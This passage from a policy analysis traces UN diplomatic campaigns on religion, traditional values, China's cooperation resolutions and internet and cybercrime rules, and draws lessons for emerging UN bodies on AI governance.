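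The main objection was to the word "defamation". Human rights belong to people, including people who mock a religion or leave it. If religions had a right to their reputation, governments could prosecute such people and cite the UN in support. USCIRF warned of a "global blasphemy law" modelled on those of Pakistan, Iran and Egypt, which it said authorities routinely used against religious minorities and dissidents. Some critics came from Muslim-majority countries. CIHRS's *Human Rights Council*, a joint statement by the Cairo Institute for Human Rights Studies and the free-speech group ARTICLE 19, argues that the resolutions undermined freedom of religion and equality as well as free expression. FIDH's *UN Human Rights Council, resolution on defamation of religions* regrets that the Council did not instead act against incitement to religious hatred, on which states already had legal obligations.

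Support in the Assembly for its resolution on defamation of religions fell from 108 votes in 2007 to 79 in 2010, and opposition rose from 51 to 67. The states that moved were mostly small and neither Western nor leaders of the Islamic bloc. ISHR, a Geneva group that supports human rights defenders, found that the Bahamas and Zambia went from abstaining in 2009 to voting no in the Assembly's committee in 2010. Barbados, Bhutan, Congo, the Democratic Republic of Congo and Gabon, an OIC member, switched from voting yes to abstaining. The UN Human Rights Council's *Combating defamation of religions* (2010) passed by only three votes, and its sponsors faced a real prospect of losing in the Council the following year.

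In March 2011 Pakistan, again for the OIC, introduced a new text, which became resolution 16/18, after talks with the United States and European governments. The Council adopted it without a vote. The resolution is about intolerance, discrimination and violence against *persons* because of their religion or belief, and does not mention defamation. The only speech it asks states to criminalise is incitement to imminent violence. Its other recommendations include education, dialogue and training for officials. Two Pakistani politicians who had criticised their country's blasphemy law were murdered early that year, which may also have made the old wording harder to defend.

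In this case the dilution benefited critics of the original phrase, though the OIC kept an annual resolution on a subject its members cared about. The new wording has lasted. CAP Freedom of Conscience's *UN Human Rights Council Adopts Twin Resolutions on Freedom of Religion* lists the 2026 version among that spring's consensus texts.

The resolutions had some effect on what UN bodies did. In March 2008 an OIC amendment also tasked the Council's expert on free expression with reporting on abuses of that freedom that amounted to racial or religious discrimination. Rights groups feared that the expert would end up policing speakers. But in July 2011 the Human Rights Committee, the independent experts who monitor the main treaty on civil and political rights, concluded that blasphemy laws are incompatible with the treaty, apart from narrow bans on incitement. Pakistan kept its blasphemy law regardless.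 In July 2023 Pakistan responded to burnings of the Qur'an in Sweden by proposing a resolution on religious hatred, which the Council passed with most Western members voting against.

### Russia and "traditional values", 2009 to 2012

The Russian Orthodox Church traces Russia's 2009 resolution on "traditional values" to a March 2008 Human Rights Council panel that included the future Patriarch Kirill, then the church's head of external relations. The resolution asked the High Commissioner for Human Rights, the UN's senior human rights official, to hold a workshop in 2010 on how a better understanding of the "traditional values of humankind" underlying human rights could help to protect those rights (summarized in UN Geneva, 2009).

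Russia wanted consensus on the UN Human Rights Council's resolution *Promoting human rights and fundamental freedoms* (2009). Rewire News Group's *UN Human Rights Council Passes "Traditional Values" Resolution* reports that 21 of the 47 members declined to endorse it. Rewire, whose writer had lobbied against the resolution, called the text fairly basic and worried mainly about what its sponsors might build on it.

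The sponsors argued that people are less likely to respect human rights if they see them as foreign, so it makes sense to show that the same values already exist in families, schools and religions. The version that passed in 2012, the UN Human Rights Council's *Promoting human rights and fundamental freedoms* (2012), refers to increasing the acceptance of rights "at the grass roots". It also bars anyone from using tradition to justify practices that violate human rights law.

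Critics thought the safeguard was too weak. Human Rights Watch's *'Traditional Values' code for human rights abuse?* (2012) called the resolution an immediate threat to vulnerable groups, including women and gay people. "Traditional" has no agreed meaning in law, so each government could define it for itself. Russia was already moving towards a national ban on "gay propaganda", which it adopted in 2013.

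Seventy-five states co-sponsored the 2012 text, but the Council vote was almost the same as three years earlier. Benin and Nigeria are on the UN's list of co-sponsors but abstained. According to the Moscow Patriarchate's report on the text, the OIC and the Arab League joined as blocs. This may be part of the explanation, since some governments would then have been listed without having made much of a decision. India, Indonesia and the Philippines were among the 25 states that voted in favour, while Botswana and Mauritius voted against.

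Russia did worse with the experts on the Advisory Committee, which a second resolution, in March 2011, had asked to study how traditional values contribute to human rights. In *Traditional Values Resolution Hijacked at Human Rights Council in Geneva*, C-Fam, a conservative American Catholic group that shared Russia's aims, reports that an early draft suited the group, but opponents then organised and the revised study was no longer useful. In September 2012 Russia said it was "impatiently" waiting for the final report, but tabled its third resolution without it. ISHR reports that Norway called for a vote and criticised Russia for not waiting. The study appeared that December. It found no agreed definition of traditional values and concluded that tradition could be used against rights as well as for them.

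C-Fam's *UN Human Rights Council Affirms Traditional Values* described the third resolution as a defeat for Europe and the United States. That was true of its wording, but in practice the campaign produced only a workshop, a study that disappointed its sponsors and a summary of "best practices". Russia did not bring a fourth "traditional values" resolution. From 2014, several of the same governments instead promoted resolutions on "protection of the family", which continued the same idea.

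### China's "mutually beneficial cooperation", from 2018

China began initiating its own resolutions in the Council only in 2017, according to Ostasien Aktuell (2023). Its March 2018 text, the UN Human Rights Council's *Promoting mutually beneficial cooperation in the field of human rights* (2018), consists mostly of agreed language that any delegate would accept. It repeats that rights are universal and indivisible and that all states must protect them whatever their political system.

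The new material takes up a few lines. One contains the phrase "a community of shared future for human beings", a version of a Xi Jinping slogan. Others describe human rights work mainly as help that governments give each other, at the request of the state concerned and according to its own priorities. The text doesn't deny any rights, but it barely covers what happens when a government refuses to cooperate.

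China argued that confrontation does not improve anyone's rights. Xinhua's *China champions win-win cooperation in advancing global human rights cause* (2021) presents the resolutions as a constructive approach and stresses that they address racism and hate speech. Many developing countries had reason to agree, having long complained that the Council examines poor countries and spares powerful ones. In 2018 the United States called for a vote and was the only country to vote no, while European governments abstained. Malaysiakini's *US and China clash at UN rights forum on Beijing text* reports that the US diplomat Jason Mack said the "feel good" language would help autocratic states at the expense of people's rights.

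The second version, the UN Human Rights Council's *Promoting mutually beneficial cooperation in the field of human rights* (2020), added each state's "inalienable right" to choose its political system without interference, and the elimination of "double standards and politicization", China's usual terms for criticism of its record. Seven countries that had abstained in 2018 now voted no: Australia, Germany, Japan, Slovakia, South Korea, Spain and Ukraine. Chile and the Democratic Republic of Congo went from yes to abstaining. China was not a member that year and could not vote for its own text. It was back on the Council in 2021, when a resolution of the same name did slightly better in the vote.

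Worden (2020), in *China's win-win at the UN Human Rights Council*, warned that China aimed to embed Xi's ideas in the Council's language and subvert its purpose. If that was the aim, the practical results were small. The 2018 resolution called for an Advisory Committee study on technical assistance. Human Rights Watch (2020) noted that the study acknowledged "serious conflicts of views" over the phrase and did not define it clearly. The 2020 resolution called for a two-hour meeting on reducing poverty and a summary of the meeting.

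The Council's response to China itself matters more. On 31 August 2022 the office of the High Commissioner published a report on Xinjiang, the home region of the Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim people, in north-west China. The report concluded that China's detention of Uyghurs and others might amount to crimes against humanity. The United States, Britain and several others then proposed that the Council debate the report, without appointing an investigator or condemning China. On 6 October the Council refused by 19 votes to 17, with 11 abstentions. China said the report rested on false information and that any developing country could be the next target.

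The roll calls show that largely the same coalition backed China's 2020 text and blocked the debate on Xinjiang, but they don't show that the cooperation resolutions led to the second result. Eleven of the 19 states that voted against the debate had voted for the 2020 text. Argentina, Brazil and Mexico had also voted for it, yet they abstained on Xinjiang, and Somalia voted for the debate. Trade, loans and a general dislike of resolutions on single countries could explain the coalition just as well as a phrase about cooperation. The High Commissioner's staff had still written and published the report, and it remains public.

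### A mandate that survived

The most successful new mandate in this group came from Latin America. In June 2016, countries including Argentina, Brazil, Chile, Mexico and Uruguay asked the Council to appoint an independent expert on violence and discrimination based on sexual orientation and gender identity. They argued that the duty to protect people from violence already covered everyone, and that someone should report on how well states fulfilled it.

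Opponents made a legal argument as well as a moral one. No UN human rights treaty mentions sexual orientation, and the African Group of states said that the term had no agreed definition in international law. Pakistan, acting for most of the OIC, proposed a series of amendments, and several passed. As a result, the resolution that created the expert post also calls on states to implement it with respect for national laws and for religious and cultural values. That wording would have suited Russia's aims in 2009. The Council still created the post, by 23 votes to 18.

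The African Group tried to stop the expert, a single appointee on a three-year contract, by asking the General Assembly to postpone the expert's work until states had settled its legal basis. The group lost by 84 votes to 77 in committee in November 2016, and by the same margin in the full Assembly the following month.

The Council has since renewed the mandate three times. ISHR's *UN renews crucial human rights expert mandate on sexual orientation* describes a campaign by 1,256 non-governmental organisations from 149 states and territories for the 2022 renewal, which passed by a close vote of 23 to 17. ISHR reported that the 2025 renewal, backed by a similar number of organisations, passed by 29 to 15. Metro Weekly's *U.N. Human Rights Council Renews LGBT Expert Mandate* (2025) names China and Pakistan among the opponents. The margin has risen and fallen with the Council's membership, so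 the wider margin in 2025 is weak evidence of a lasting trend. Still, by compromising on wording, the sponsors secured a mandate that has given the expert nearly a decade to visit countries and publish reports.

### Why expert advice did not go the sponsors' way

Independent experts caused trouble for the sponsors in all three attempts at reframing. FIDH says that UN specialists had criticised the idea of defamation of religions as contrary to human rights law. The Advisory Committee disappointed Russia and gave China a study without a clear definition. Governments had nominated and elected the committee's members, but a study required someone to define the sponsor's phrase, which delegates had been able to avoid doing.

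That is mildly encouraging for the AI Panel, whose members also serve in a personal capacity. The Panel may reject an idea that a government asks it to endorse. The experts changed few votes, however. Russia's third text passed before its study was finished, and China's second passed after the Advisory Committee had reported. They influenced how officials and courts could later interpret the wording. If the AI bodies follow this pattern, a careful Panel report could limit how far governments stretch a term such as "human-centric" without preventing them from voting for it.

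### The Council since 2025

President Trump ordered the United States out of the Council in February 2025. The Council lost a delegation that lobbied smaller states and called for votes, as it had on China's text in 2018, but it did not lose a vote, because the US term as a member had ended a few weeks earlier. Later that year the United States stayed away from the Universal Periodic Review, in which every country answers questions from others about its human rights record. Nicaragua had already broken with the Council in February, as the Universal Rights Group's *Report on the 58th session of the Human Rights Council* records. ISHR's *HRC63* (2026), a joint assessment by campaign groups, calls for a debate on persistent refusal to cooperate, because the review depends on every state taking part.

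China's resolutions have passed more easily since then. In July 2025 the Council adopted China's resolution on the contribution of development to human rights without a vote, for the first time since China introduced the subject in 2017, according to *UNHRC adopts China-initiated human rights resolution by consensus without a vote* (2025), a repost of Chinese state media. That October a Chinese text on economic and social rights, which CGTN (2025) says nearly 70 countries backed, also passed by consensus.

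The American departure only partly explains the lack of a vote, since the United States was also outside the Council in June 2020, when 16 countries voted against China. Perhaps the newer texts are milder, or European governments are saving their objections for disputes they think more important. Vote summaries do not show which, because countries do not have to explain a vote that did not take place.

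Attempts to amend other states' draft resolutions have mostly failed. States proposed 25 written amendments in autumn 2025, and none succeeded, according to the Universal Rights Group's *Report on the 60th session of the Human Rights Council*. In summer 2026 they proposed 20, of which the Council rejected nine and the sponsors withdrew the rest. In spring 2026 the Council renewed the mandates of its experts on torture and on freedom of expression without a vote, according to UN Geneva's *Human Rights Council Concludes Sixty-First Regular Session after Adopting 38 Resolutions* (2026). Yet 21 of the 47 members abstained on a resolution to mark the sixtieth anniversary of the two main human rights treaties.

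Funding shortfalls may do more damage than amendments. UN Geneva (2025) reported that in July 2025 the Council discussed a letter in which the High Commissioner listed work it had ordered that his office could not deliver. According to ISHR, by October 2026 cuts to reports and resources affected about one in four of the experts with thematic mandates. Unlike in the traditional-values case, the wording stays the same while the work behind it shrinks. The AI Panel and the Dialogue also lack secure funding, and a government that wants less scrutiny can benefit from a shortfall without voting against anything.

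Elections don't offer much of a check either. In October 2026 the regional groups put forward only as many candidates as there were seats, and the Assembly approved all 15 new members (ISHR, *Uncontested vote lands 15 new States at the UN Human Rights Council*, 2026). Velez's review for the International Commission of Jurists, *UN Human Rights Council once again navigates troubled waters* (2026), places the autumn session in the context of a major restructuring of the whole UN.

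### Council texts on AI

AI first came before the Human Rights Council as part of a wider subject, "new and emerging digital technologies", on which the Council passed resolutions in 2019, 2021, 2023 and 2025. South Korea led the latest, *New and emerging digital technologies and human rights* (2025), which the Council adopted without a vote. The South Korean foreign ministry's *UN Human Rights Council Adopts ROK-led Resolution* (2025) describes it as a foundation for new human rights norms.

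Negotiations were harder in spring 2025 over a Norwegian text on new technologies and human rights defenders, the UN's term for people who campaign for others' rights. Forum Menschenrechte's *FMR Bericht zur 58. Tagung des UN MRR* (2025), a report by a German network of rights groups, says some states questioned the term, 26 years after the Assembly had adopted a declaration on the subject. Russia, whose Council membership the Assembly had suspended in 2022, proposed three amendments with Chinese support. The text still passed by consensus, and ISHR's *HRC58* (2025) called it a major win. The established wording favoured the defenders, much as Bloomfield's idea of the advantages of the status quo would predict.

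In summer 2026 the Council requested two studies, one on AI in disinformation and the other on threats to free expression, including the misuse of AI. Both requests passed without a vote, according to UN Geneva's *Human Rights Council Concludes Sixty-Second Regular Session after Adopting 28 Resolutions* (2026). The studies are not due until the Council's sixty-seventh session, which on the usual calendar means early 2028, a long time given the pace of AI development. In June, a report from the High Commissioner had set out states' duties throughout the life of an AI system, centred on checks for human rights harm, according to the summary in the University of Padova Human Rights Centre's *United Nations High Commissioner for Human Rights* (2026).

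At the opening of the autumn session, Volker Türk, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, called for common safety limits and independent verification, according to Arete News' *U.N. rights chief pushes AI 'red lines'* (2026). Under independent verification, someone other than the developer would check whether a system stays within the limits.

China's emphasis was different. At a side event that month, its diplomat Wang Nian spoke of using AI to support disabled people, the elderly, women and children (Xinhua, *China hosts event themed "AI empowering human rights development" in Geneva*, 2026). On 5 October the Council adopted by consensus a text that China proposed on behalf of 47 countries, covering accessibility and the opportunities and challenges of AI (Xinhua's *Human Rights Council adopts China-proposed resolution on accessibility for all* (2026) gives China's account). AI that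 lets a blind person use a phone is a real benefit, but the focus on accessibility also makes it easy to support AI and human rights together without mentioning police cameras.

The next day the Council adopted resolution 63/15, its first detailed text devoted only to AI and human rights, again without a vote. Thirteen states from four UN regions co-sponsored it. In the Institute for Ethics in AI's *Towards a global AI human rights law?*, the law professor Yuval Shany welcomes the resolution but thinks it falls short in several ways. By his account, it applies existing international law to the design, development, use and governance of AI, and asks states and companies to assess the harm their systems may do. It also cites the Panel's preliminary report and the Dialogue, so at least one UN body is already paying attention to the new bodies.

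La Télé's *IA* (2026), a Swiss agency report, highlights tougher provisions, including a ban on applications that do not respect human rights and human control over decisions that involve AI. The ban closely resembles what the General Assembly had already said in March 2024, which would help explain why nobody forced a vote. La Télé also mentions developing countries' concerns, including access to digital infrastructure and a part in discussions of regulation. Shany's summary adds technology transfer and open models. The text covers both individual rights and access to AI, and neither has yet displaced the other.

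In a joint assessment, ISHR and other groups welcomed what the resolution says about economic and social rights, the environment and the concentration of wealth. But they regretted that it does not deal adequately with AI-enabled surveillance or the freedoms of assembly and association, although the use of AI for surveillance and control already threatens the work of rights defenders. The Council will hold a discussion on AI in June 2027, and the High Commissioner's office must report a few months later.

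## Internet and cyber rules: case histories since 2003

For more than twenty years, governments have argued about both what the rules for the internet should be and whether governments should be the ones to make them. Delegates to the Human Rights Council also argue about what to decide, but they accept that governments make the decisions.

No government or UN agency runs the internet. Tens of thousands of networks, most of them private, agree to carry one another's traffic. Engineers write the shared technical rules in groups that anyone can join, and ICANN, a non-profit organisation in California, coordinates domain names and numerical addresses. Diplomats call such arrangements multistakeholder, because companies, engineers and civil society groups take part alongside governments. Governments that would prefer an intergovernmental process, in which only states decide, usually favour the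 International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for telecommunications, where each member state has one vote.

Defenders of the multistakeholder model argue that network operators know which rules would break the network, and that governments that censor their own citizens should not have a vote on everyone else's connection. Their opponents reply that nobody elected the companies, that the biggest are American, and that a small country has more influence where each state has a vote than at an engineering meeting. These objections have some merit. *Defending Democratic Norms in Global Tech Governance* summarises a 2024 workshop held by its publisher, the National Endowment for Democracy, an American foundation that opposes state control of the internet. Participants admitted that companies dominate some multistakeholder bodies and that campaigners struggle to get funding and visas.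 The participants thought China was exploiting the resulting resentment.

### The World Summit on the Information Society, 2003 to 2005

The UN held the World Summit on the Information Society in two parts, in Geneva in December 2003 and in Tunis in November 2005. Many developing countries came mainly to ask for money to get their populations online. A group that included China, Brazil and Iran also objected to ICANN's contract with the US Department of Commerce, which had to approve any change to the internet's master list of top-level domains, so in principle Washington could have removed another country's domain.

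Governments could not settle the matter in Geneva, so they asked the UN Secretary-General to appoint a working group. Its 40 members came from governments, companies and civil society. In July 2005 the group proposed four models, ranging from small adjustments to a new intergovernmental council. It also offered a definition of internet governance in which governments, companies and civil society have "respective roles". The UN General Assembly's *Outcome document of the high-level meeting of the General Assembly* (2025) reaffirms that definition twenty years later.

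That autumn the European Union, which had been close to the American position, proposed a larger role for governments. The United States lobbied hard against the idea. Negotiators reached a deal the night before the Tunis summit opened, working from a text by Masood Khan, a Pakistani diplomat. ICANN kept its functions and the United States kept its contract. In return, the Secretary-General would convene an Internet Governance Forum, an annual meeting open to everyone, with no power to supervise anybody or make binding decisions. Governments also promised one another "enhanced cooperation" on public policy for the internet but did not define the term.

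This was a case of dilution, because the demand for government control survived only as a forum without powers and an undefined promise of "enhanced cooperation". The outcome could also be classed as resilience, since ICANN kept its role despite a worldwide challenge and the promise required no concession from the United States. The US government gave up its contract with ICANN in 2016, but it handed oversight to a multistakeholder community rather than to other governments. Still, the vague wording kept the demand alive. A UN working group on enhanced cooperation finished in 2018 without agreeing on any recommendations, and governments were still complaining in 2025 that nobody had carried out the promise.

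### The Dubai telecommunications conference, 2012

In December 2012 the ITU brought 151 member states to Dubai to revise the International Telecommunication Regulations, a treaty, last revised in 1988, on how countries connect international calls and pay each other for them. According to Pepper and Sharp, who worked for the network equipment company Cisco, developing countries stood to lose income as the old payment system declined. The country where a call began paid the country where it ended, often well above cost. Rich countries made more of the calls, so the payments in effect subsidized developing countries and supplied them with hard currency. Competition and internet calling had been reducing these payments for years.

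Several governments wanted to do much more than fix the payment rules. Their proposals included a definition of the internet, a right for each country to regulate its "national segment", and rules on names and addresses. At the end of the first week, Russia, China and six Arab states announced a draft that would give governments the right to manage the internet. The United States and most European governments did not want the treaty to cover the internet at all.

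The chair, Mohamed Al Ghanim of the United Arab Emirates, put together a compromise that kept the word "internet" out of the treaty and added a clause stating that the treaty did not cover content. He also included a sentence on human rights, partly because critics feared that new articles on spam and network security would be used to justify censorship. A separate, non-binding resolution dealt with the internet instead.

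Even the resolution favoured the governments that had wanted more control. It endorsed the multistakeholder model as described in one paragraph of the Tunis text, which reserves public policy for governments. Pepper and Sharp note that several countries also asked to cite another Tunis paragraph, recognising that the existing arrangements worked, but the resolution left it out. Governments had already agreed to both paragraphs, so the choice of which to quote mattered as much as any new drafting.

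At about 1:30 a.m. on 13 December, the chair, Al Ghanim, asked delegates to raise their name plates for a "sense of the room", and declared the resolution adopted. Ermert (2012), in *WCIT Split After Split “Vote” On Internet Governance Resolution*, reported that the ITU normally decides by consensus and that its secretary-general had promised to continue doing so. New Zealand later asked Al Ghanim to record that it had voted against the resolution. According to the ITU transcript, he replied that what had happened "was not a vote".

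The real vote came that evening and concerned human rights. Sudan and Cuba, both under sanctions, had proposed that states should have a right of access to internet sites. By the time of the vote, the proposal was for a right of member states to international telecommunication services. Opponents replied that human rights belong to individuals, not states, much as critics of "defamation of religions" had said that such rights do not belong to faiths. The chair and the secretary-general tried to dissuade the sponsors. Iran called for a vote and won it by 77 to 33, with eight abstentions, according to EDRi's *WCIT* (2012), an account by a lawyer at ARTICLE 19. The United States announced that it would not sign the treaty, and the United Kingdom, Sweden and others followed.

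Of the 144 delegations entitled to sign, 89 signed and 55 did not. Observers disagree about how much the vote affected the number of signatures. Pepper and Sharp think the late addition split the conference more than any other dispute did, and ARTICLE 19's lawyer considered the chair's package just about acceptable without it. But Ermert reported before the vote that the American and European camp would refuse to sign if the treaty had even the slightest implication for the internet. The vote probably dissuaded undecided delegations from signing a treaty that the United States was already likely to reject.

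Developing countries did not vote or sign as one bloc. The ITU's *Conference concludes in Dubai* (2012) quotes the secretary-general as saying that the signatories represented most of the world's people and the great majority of those without a connection. But Kenya, Costa Rica, Colombia and India did not sign. In Asia, Bangladesh, Malaysia, Nepal and Thailand signed, according to Fierce Wireless' *Fear and loathing at the WCIT* (2012).

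The new treaty took effect in 2015 for the countries that joined it, and the others stayed under the 1988 version. The split made little difference to internet users because both versions let network operators make their own arrangements outside the treaty, and the countries that refused to sign carried most internet traffic (CircleID, 2012).

This episode is best described as displacement, because the ITU tried to take up the subject and the governments with most of the networks kept it elsewhere. The strongest objection is that the ITU had never controlled the internet, so nothing moved, and one could equally call the result resilience on the part of ICANN and the engineering groups. The ITU also still has a large following, and 179 of its 194 members attended its main conference in Doha in November 2026. On treaty-making for the internet, however, the disagreement from Dubai continues.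 CircleID's *ITU Sets Four-Year Priorities for Network Resilience, Connectivity and AI Standards* reports that some governments at Doha wanted to reopen negotiations on the treaty and others wanted to end the review. The ITU's closing announcement does not include the outcome.

### A code of conduct and two cyber-security groups, 2011 to 2025

In September 2011 China, Russia, Tajikistan and Uzbekistan sent the Secretary-General an "international code of conduct for information security" and invited other states to subscribe to it. Few governments would oppose the code's pledge not to use technology for hostile acts, but subscribers would also have promised to help curb information that "incites terrorism, secessionism or extremism" or that undermines another country's political stability. Western governments use the term "cyber-security" for the protection of networks and data, while the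 sponsors used "information security" to cover what people read as well.

Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan joined the sponsors for a revised version of the code of conduct for information security in January 2015. It dropped the passage on political stability and added information that inflames ethnic or religious hatred to the kinds that states would help curb. It also called for all states to have the same role in running the internet. The sponsors never put either version to a vote, and hardly any states outside the group subscribed.

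The UN worked on state conduct online through small groups of government experts, who could adopt a report only if all of them agreed. The 2015 group, which had 20 members and included China, Russia and the United States, listed 11 voluntary norms, including that states should not damage another country's critical infrastructure. The General Assembly endorsed the report by consensus. The next group failed to agree on a report in 2017 because its members disagreed over how international law, including the right of self-defence, applies to cyber-attacks.

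Russia then proposed a working group open to every UN member, and the United States proposed another group of 25 experts. Western governments objected that Russia's resolution quoted the experts' 2015 report selectively. In December 2018 the Assembly approved both proposals, Russia's by 119 votes to 46 with 14 abstentions and the American one by 138 to 12 with 16 abstentions. Since the UN has only 193 members, at least 64 states must have voted for both. A small country that had never had an expert on the panel gained a seat in the working group and lost nothing by supporting the expert group too.

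Diplomats had feared that the two groups would produce competing rules, but in 2021 both adopted reports by consensus and reaffirmed the 2015 norms. The United States and Russia then let the expert format lapse. A second open working group ran until July 2025, when states agreed to replace it with a permanent body, also open to all UN members.

The change of venue was a case of displacement, since Russia could not get what it wanted in the small group and took the subject to a larger one, which has outlasted it. There is good evidence of resilience in the content, however. The code of conduct's rules on information did not enter the agreed norms, and Russia's preferred forum confirmed standards that the United States had helped to write. That forum was also more closed than its title suggests. Any member state could block an organisation without UN accreditation from attending formal meetings,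 and several did so.

### The UN Cybercrime Convention, 2019 to 2026

European states already had a treaty on cybercrime, the Council of Europe's Budapest Convention of 2001, which any country can ask to join. Russia never joined, objecting in particular to an article that allows police to obtain data stored in another country with the consent of whoever may lawfully disclose it. In December 2019 the General Assembly voted 79 to 60, with 33 abstentions, to adopt Russia's resolution to negotiate a new global treaty. The United States and EU member states voted against it.

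The states that had lost the vote took part in the cybercrime negotiations and worked on the rules. In 2021 the Assembly accepted a Brazilian amendment that required a two-thirds majority for the negotiating committee's substantive decisions when it could not reach consensus. Russia and its allies could no longer win those decisions by a few votes. The committee's chair, the Algerian diplomat Faouzia Boumaiza Mebarki, and the UN Office on Drugs and Crime drew up a list of campaign groups, academics and companies, which the member states approved, according to Digital Watch's *Ad Hoc Committee on Cybercrime*. Those on the list could speak but not vote.

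Russia's 2021 draft contained more than twenty offences, among them extremism and calls for subversive activity. The final treaty has eleven, which range from hacking and online fraud to child sexual abuse material. None makes political speech a crime. One article forbids reading the treaty as permission to suppress human rights, including freedom of expression, conscience and assembly. In the last session, in August 2024, Iran asked for a vote to delete that provision and lost by 102 to 23, with 26 abstentions. A state may also refuse another state's request for help if it has good reason to believe that the request is meant to punish someone for political opinions, religion, sex or race.

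Rights groups lost on several other points. The limits on police powers, such as review by a judge, apply under each country's domestic law and only "as appropriate". Negotiators kept a reference to proportionality there but left out the principles of legality and necessity. Researchers who test systems for flaws got no firm protection from prosecution. Most seriously, states can ask one another for electronic evidence about any offence punishable by at least four years in prison, which in some countries includes criticising the government. Participants in the National Endowment for Democracy workshop feared that such requests would help autocracies pursue dissidents abroad.

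The General Assembly adopted the UN Convention against Cybercrime without a vote on 24 December 2024. According to the United Nations, 71 states and the European Union signed it in Hanoi on 25 and 26 October 2025. Tech Policy Press called the ceremony highly state-centric and reported complaints about Vietnam's record on digital rights. It also noted that Canada, New Zealand and the United States had not signed, though the United States had not ruled out doing so later, according to the Global Initiative Against Transnational Organized Crime.

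The treaty is not close to taking effect. It needs 40 ratifications and enters into force 90 days after the last of these, according to The Record. The Dutch Treaty Database's *United Nations Convention against Cybercrime* lists 78 signatures up to 23 June 2026, when Estonia signed, and three ratifications, by Qatar, Azerbaijan and Vietnam. States can sign until the end of 2026, according to the UN Office on Drugs and Crime (UNODC).

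The reservations show how much the convention leaves to each government. Qatar declared itself not bound by the three articles on child sexual abuse material, grooming and the sharing of intimate images without consent, saying they conflict with Islamic law, national legislation and its values. Vietnam declared that the convention has no direct effect in its legal system and that it will apply the provisions in line with its own law. These declarations are a bad sign for safeguards that already depend on domestic law.

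Dilution fits this case best, since Russia lost its speech offences and rights groups got safeguards with large exceptions. Critics would call it capture, because Russia started the process and its allies now have the powers over evidence that they wanted. That argument is stronger than the defeat of Iran's amendment might suggest, since police in repressive states can use the evidence provisions even though the treaty contains no speech offences. But the committee was asked to write a global cybercrime treaty, and most EU countries and the United Kingdom signed the result. They would have been very unlikely to sign Russia's draft. The question may also reopen. When the Assembly adopted the convention, it told the committee to meet again within two years to work on a protocol that could add offences.

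### The twenty-year review, December 2025

The Internet Governance Forum's mandate had always been temporary. Governments renewed it for five years in 2010 and for ten in 2015, so it was due to expire in 2025. By then the forum had grown considerably. More than 9,000 people took part in the 2025 meeting in Norway, according to its *IGF 2025 Progress Report* (2026), and over 170 countries, regions and youth groups had started forums of their own.

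Two ambassadors, Ekitela Lokaale of Kenya and Suela Janina of Albania, drafted the review for the General Assembly. They published a first version in August 2025 and revised it several times. In a silence procedure, a text passes unless a state objects before a deadline. According to Afnic, the association that manages France's .fr domain and had lobbied for the Forum, governments used this procedure to object to several dozen paragraphs of the third revision, and then to a compromise fourth version. The President of the General Assembly then stepped in, and the Assembly adopted the text without a vote on 17 December.

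Most of the disputes were about other subjects. Ermert reported in *Internet Governance* that the United States asked for the most deletions, on subjects including climate, gender equality and inclusion. Russia again failed to win more authority for the UN and the ITU. The G77 and China wanted more money for developing countries and a stronger dialogue for governments within the Forum.

The Assembly made the Forum a permanent UN forum, with a secretariat in the UN's Department of Economic and Social Affairs. Governments repeated that internet governance must stay "global and multi-stakeholder in nature". The G77 had proposed a segment for governments, but this was weakened to a request that the Forum facilitate "a dialogue among Governments with the participation of all stakeholders". Iraq, speaking for the G77 and China, regretted the change, according to Digital Watch's *Afternoon session*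 (2025), a transcript of the meeting. India welcomed the permanent mandate but still wanted a "primary role" for states in global decisions.

When specialists met in April 2026 to work out the details, they weakened the idea further. They recommended that the government dialogue adapt existing formats, such as the ministerial meetings that host countries already hold, instead of creating a parallel process. The Internet Governance Forum's *Implementing the IGF permanent mandate* (2026), which records their views, also warns that the UN's regular budget will cover only part of the costs. The UN secretariat had estimated the cost at about $1.4 million, including six posts, and had made even that dependent on the UN having enough cash.

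Of the five outcomes, this is the clearest case of resilience. The Forum kept its open membership and gained a permanent mandate, despite great-power hostility to much of the text. The best counter-argument is that the Forum was never under much threat. Ermert wrote that delegations easily agreed on its permanence, and it survived partly because it was weak, since delegations have little reason to fight a body that can't bind anyone. This has some force, but the Forum was up for renewal in a year when the United States was attacking UN digital bodies in general. At the same meeting, the American delegate opposed any mention of the AI Panel while supporting the multistakeholder model for the internet. The Forum had companies and engineers who wanted it to continue, and the Panel does not yet have comparable support.

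### What recurred, and how much of it applies to AI

None of the five results is capture, though this may be partly because capture is hard to detect in a case history. When a government packs a meeting with friendly organisations, or offers to host a forum to improve its image, it leaves less evidence than a lost vote does. The table lists the conditions that varied.

| Episode | Who wrote the text | How states decided | Who stayed out | Result |
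|---|---|---|---|---|
| World Summit, 2005 | A mixed working group, then a Pakistani diplomat | Consensus | Nobody | Dilution |
| Dubai treaty, 2012 | The Emirati chair, with one late amendment from the floor | A show of name plates, then a vote of 77 to 33 | 55 of 144 states | Displacement |
| Cyber-security groups, 2018 | Russia and the United States, separately | Two votes, 119 to 46 and 138 to 12 | Few: both groups reported by consensus | Displacement |
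| Cybercrime Convention, 2024 | An Algerian chair, after a Russian proposal | A vote of 79 to 60 to start, none at the end | The United States, Canada and India, among others | Dilution |
| Twenty-year review, 2025 | Kenya and Albania | Consensus | Nobody, but many dissociated themselves from parts | Resilience |

Who drafted a text mattered a good deal to whether states accepted it. China and Russia wrote the code of conduct alone, and it was never adopted. Russia's cybercrime draft became acceptable to Europe only after a chair with no stake in Russia's wording rewrote it. In Tunis and New York, diplomats from countries outside the main dispute produced texts that everyone could accept, but only by leaving them vague. Dubai is a partial exception because a chair's compromise failed there, though only after a late amendment changed it.

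The Dialogue's co-chairs are in a similar position with the "common understandings" due in 2027. Judging by these episodes, the result will probably be a text that most governments accept and that is vague on human control, surveillance and company duties. Unlike the five drafters, the Panel's experts can write their report without governments agreeing on the wording, which also means that no government is committed to what they write.

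Voting was much more useful for starting negotiations than for finishing them. A simple majority created the cybercrime committee and the open working group, and opponents joined both because they did not want others to write the rules without them. The 77 votes in Dubai passed a clause that few people have had reason to cite since, and lost the treaty a good part of its membership. The two-thirds rule for cybercrime seems to have helped, since neither side could pass a text alone and both therefore had a reason to bargain.

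The General Assembly can decide most AI questions by simple majority. The committee vote on Russia's AI resolution, 79 to 57, was close to the 79 to 60 vote that began work on the cybercrime treaty. The comparison is imperfect because the AI text did not open treaty negotiations, but it suggests that a later proposal for an AI convention could pass over Western objections. If one does, the experience with cybercrime suggests that objecting states would do better to take part and bargain over the procedure early.

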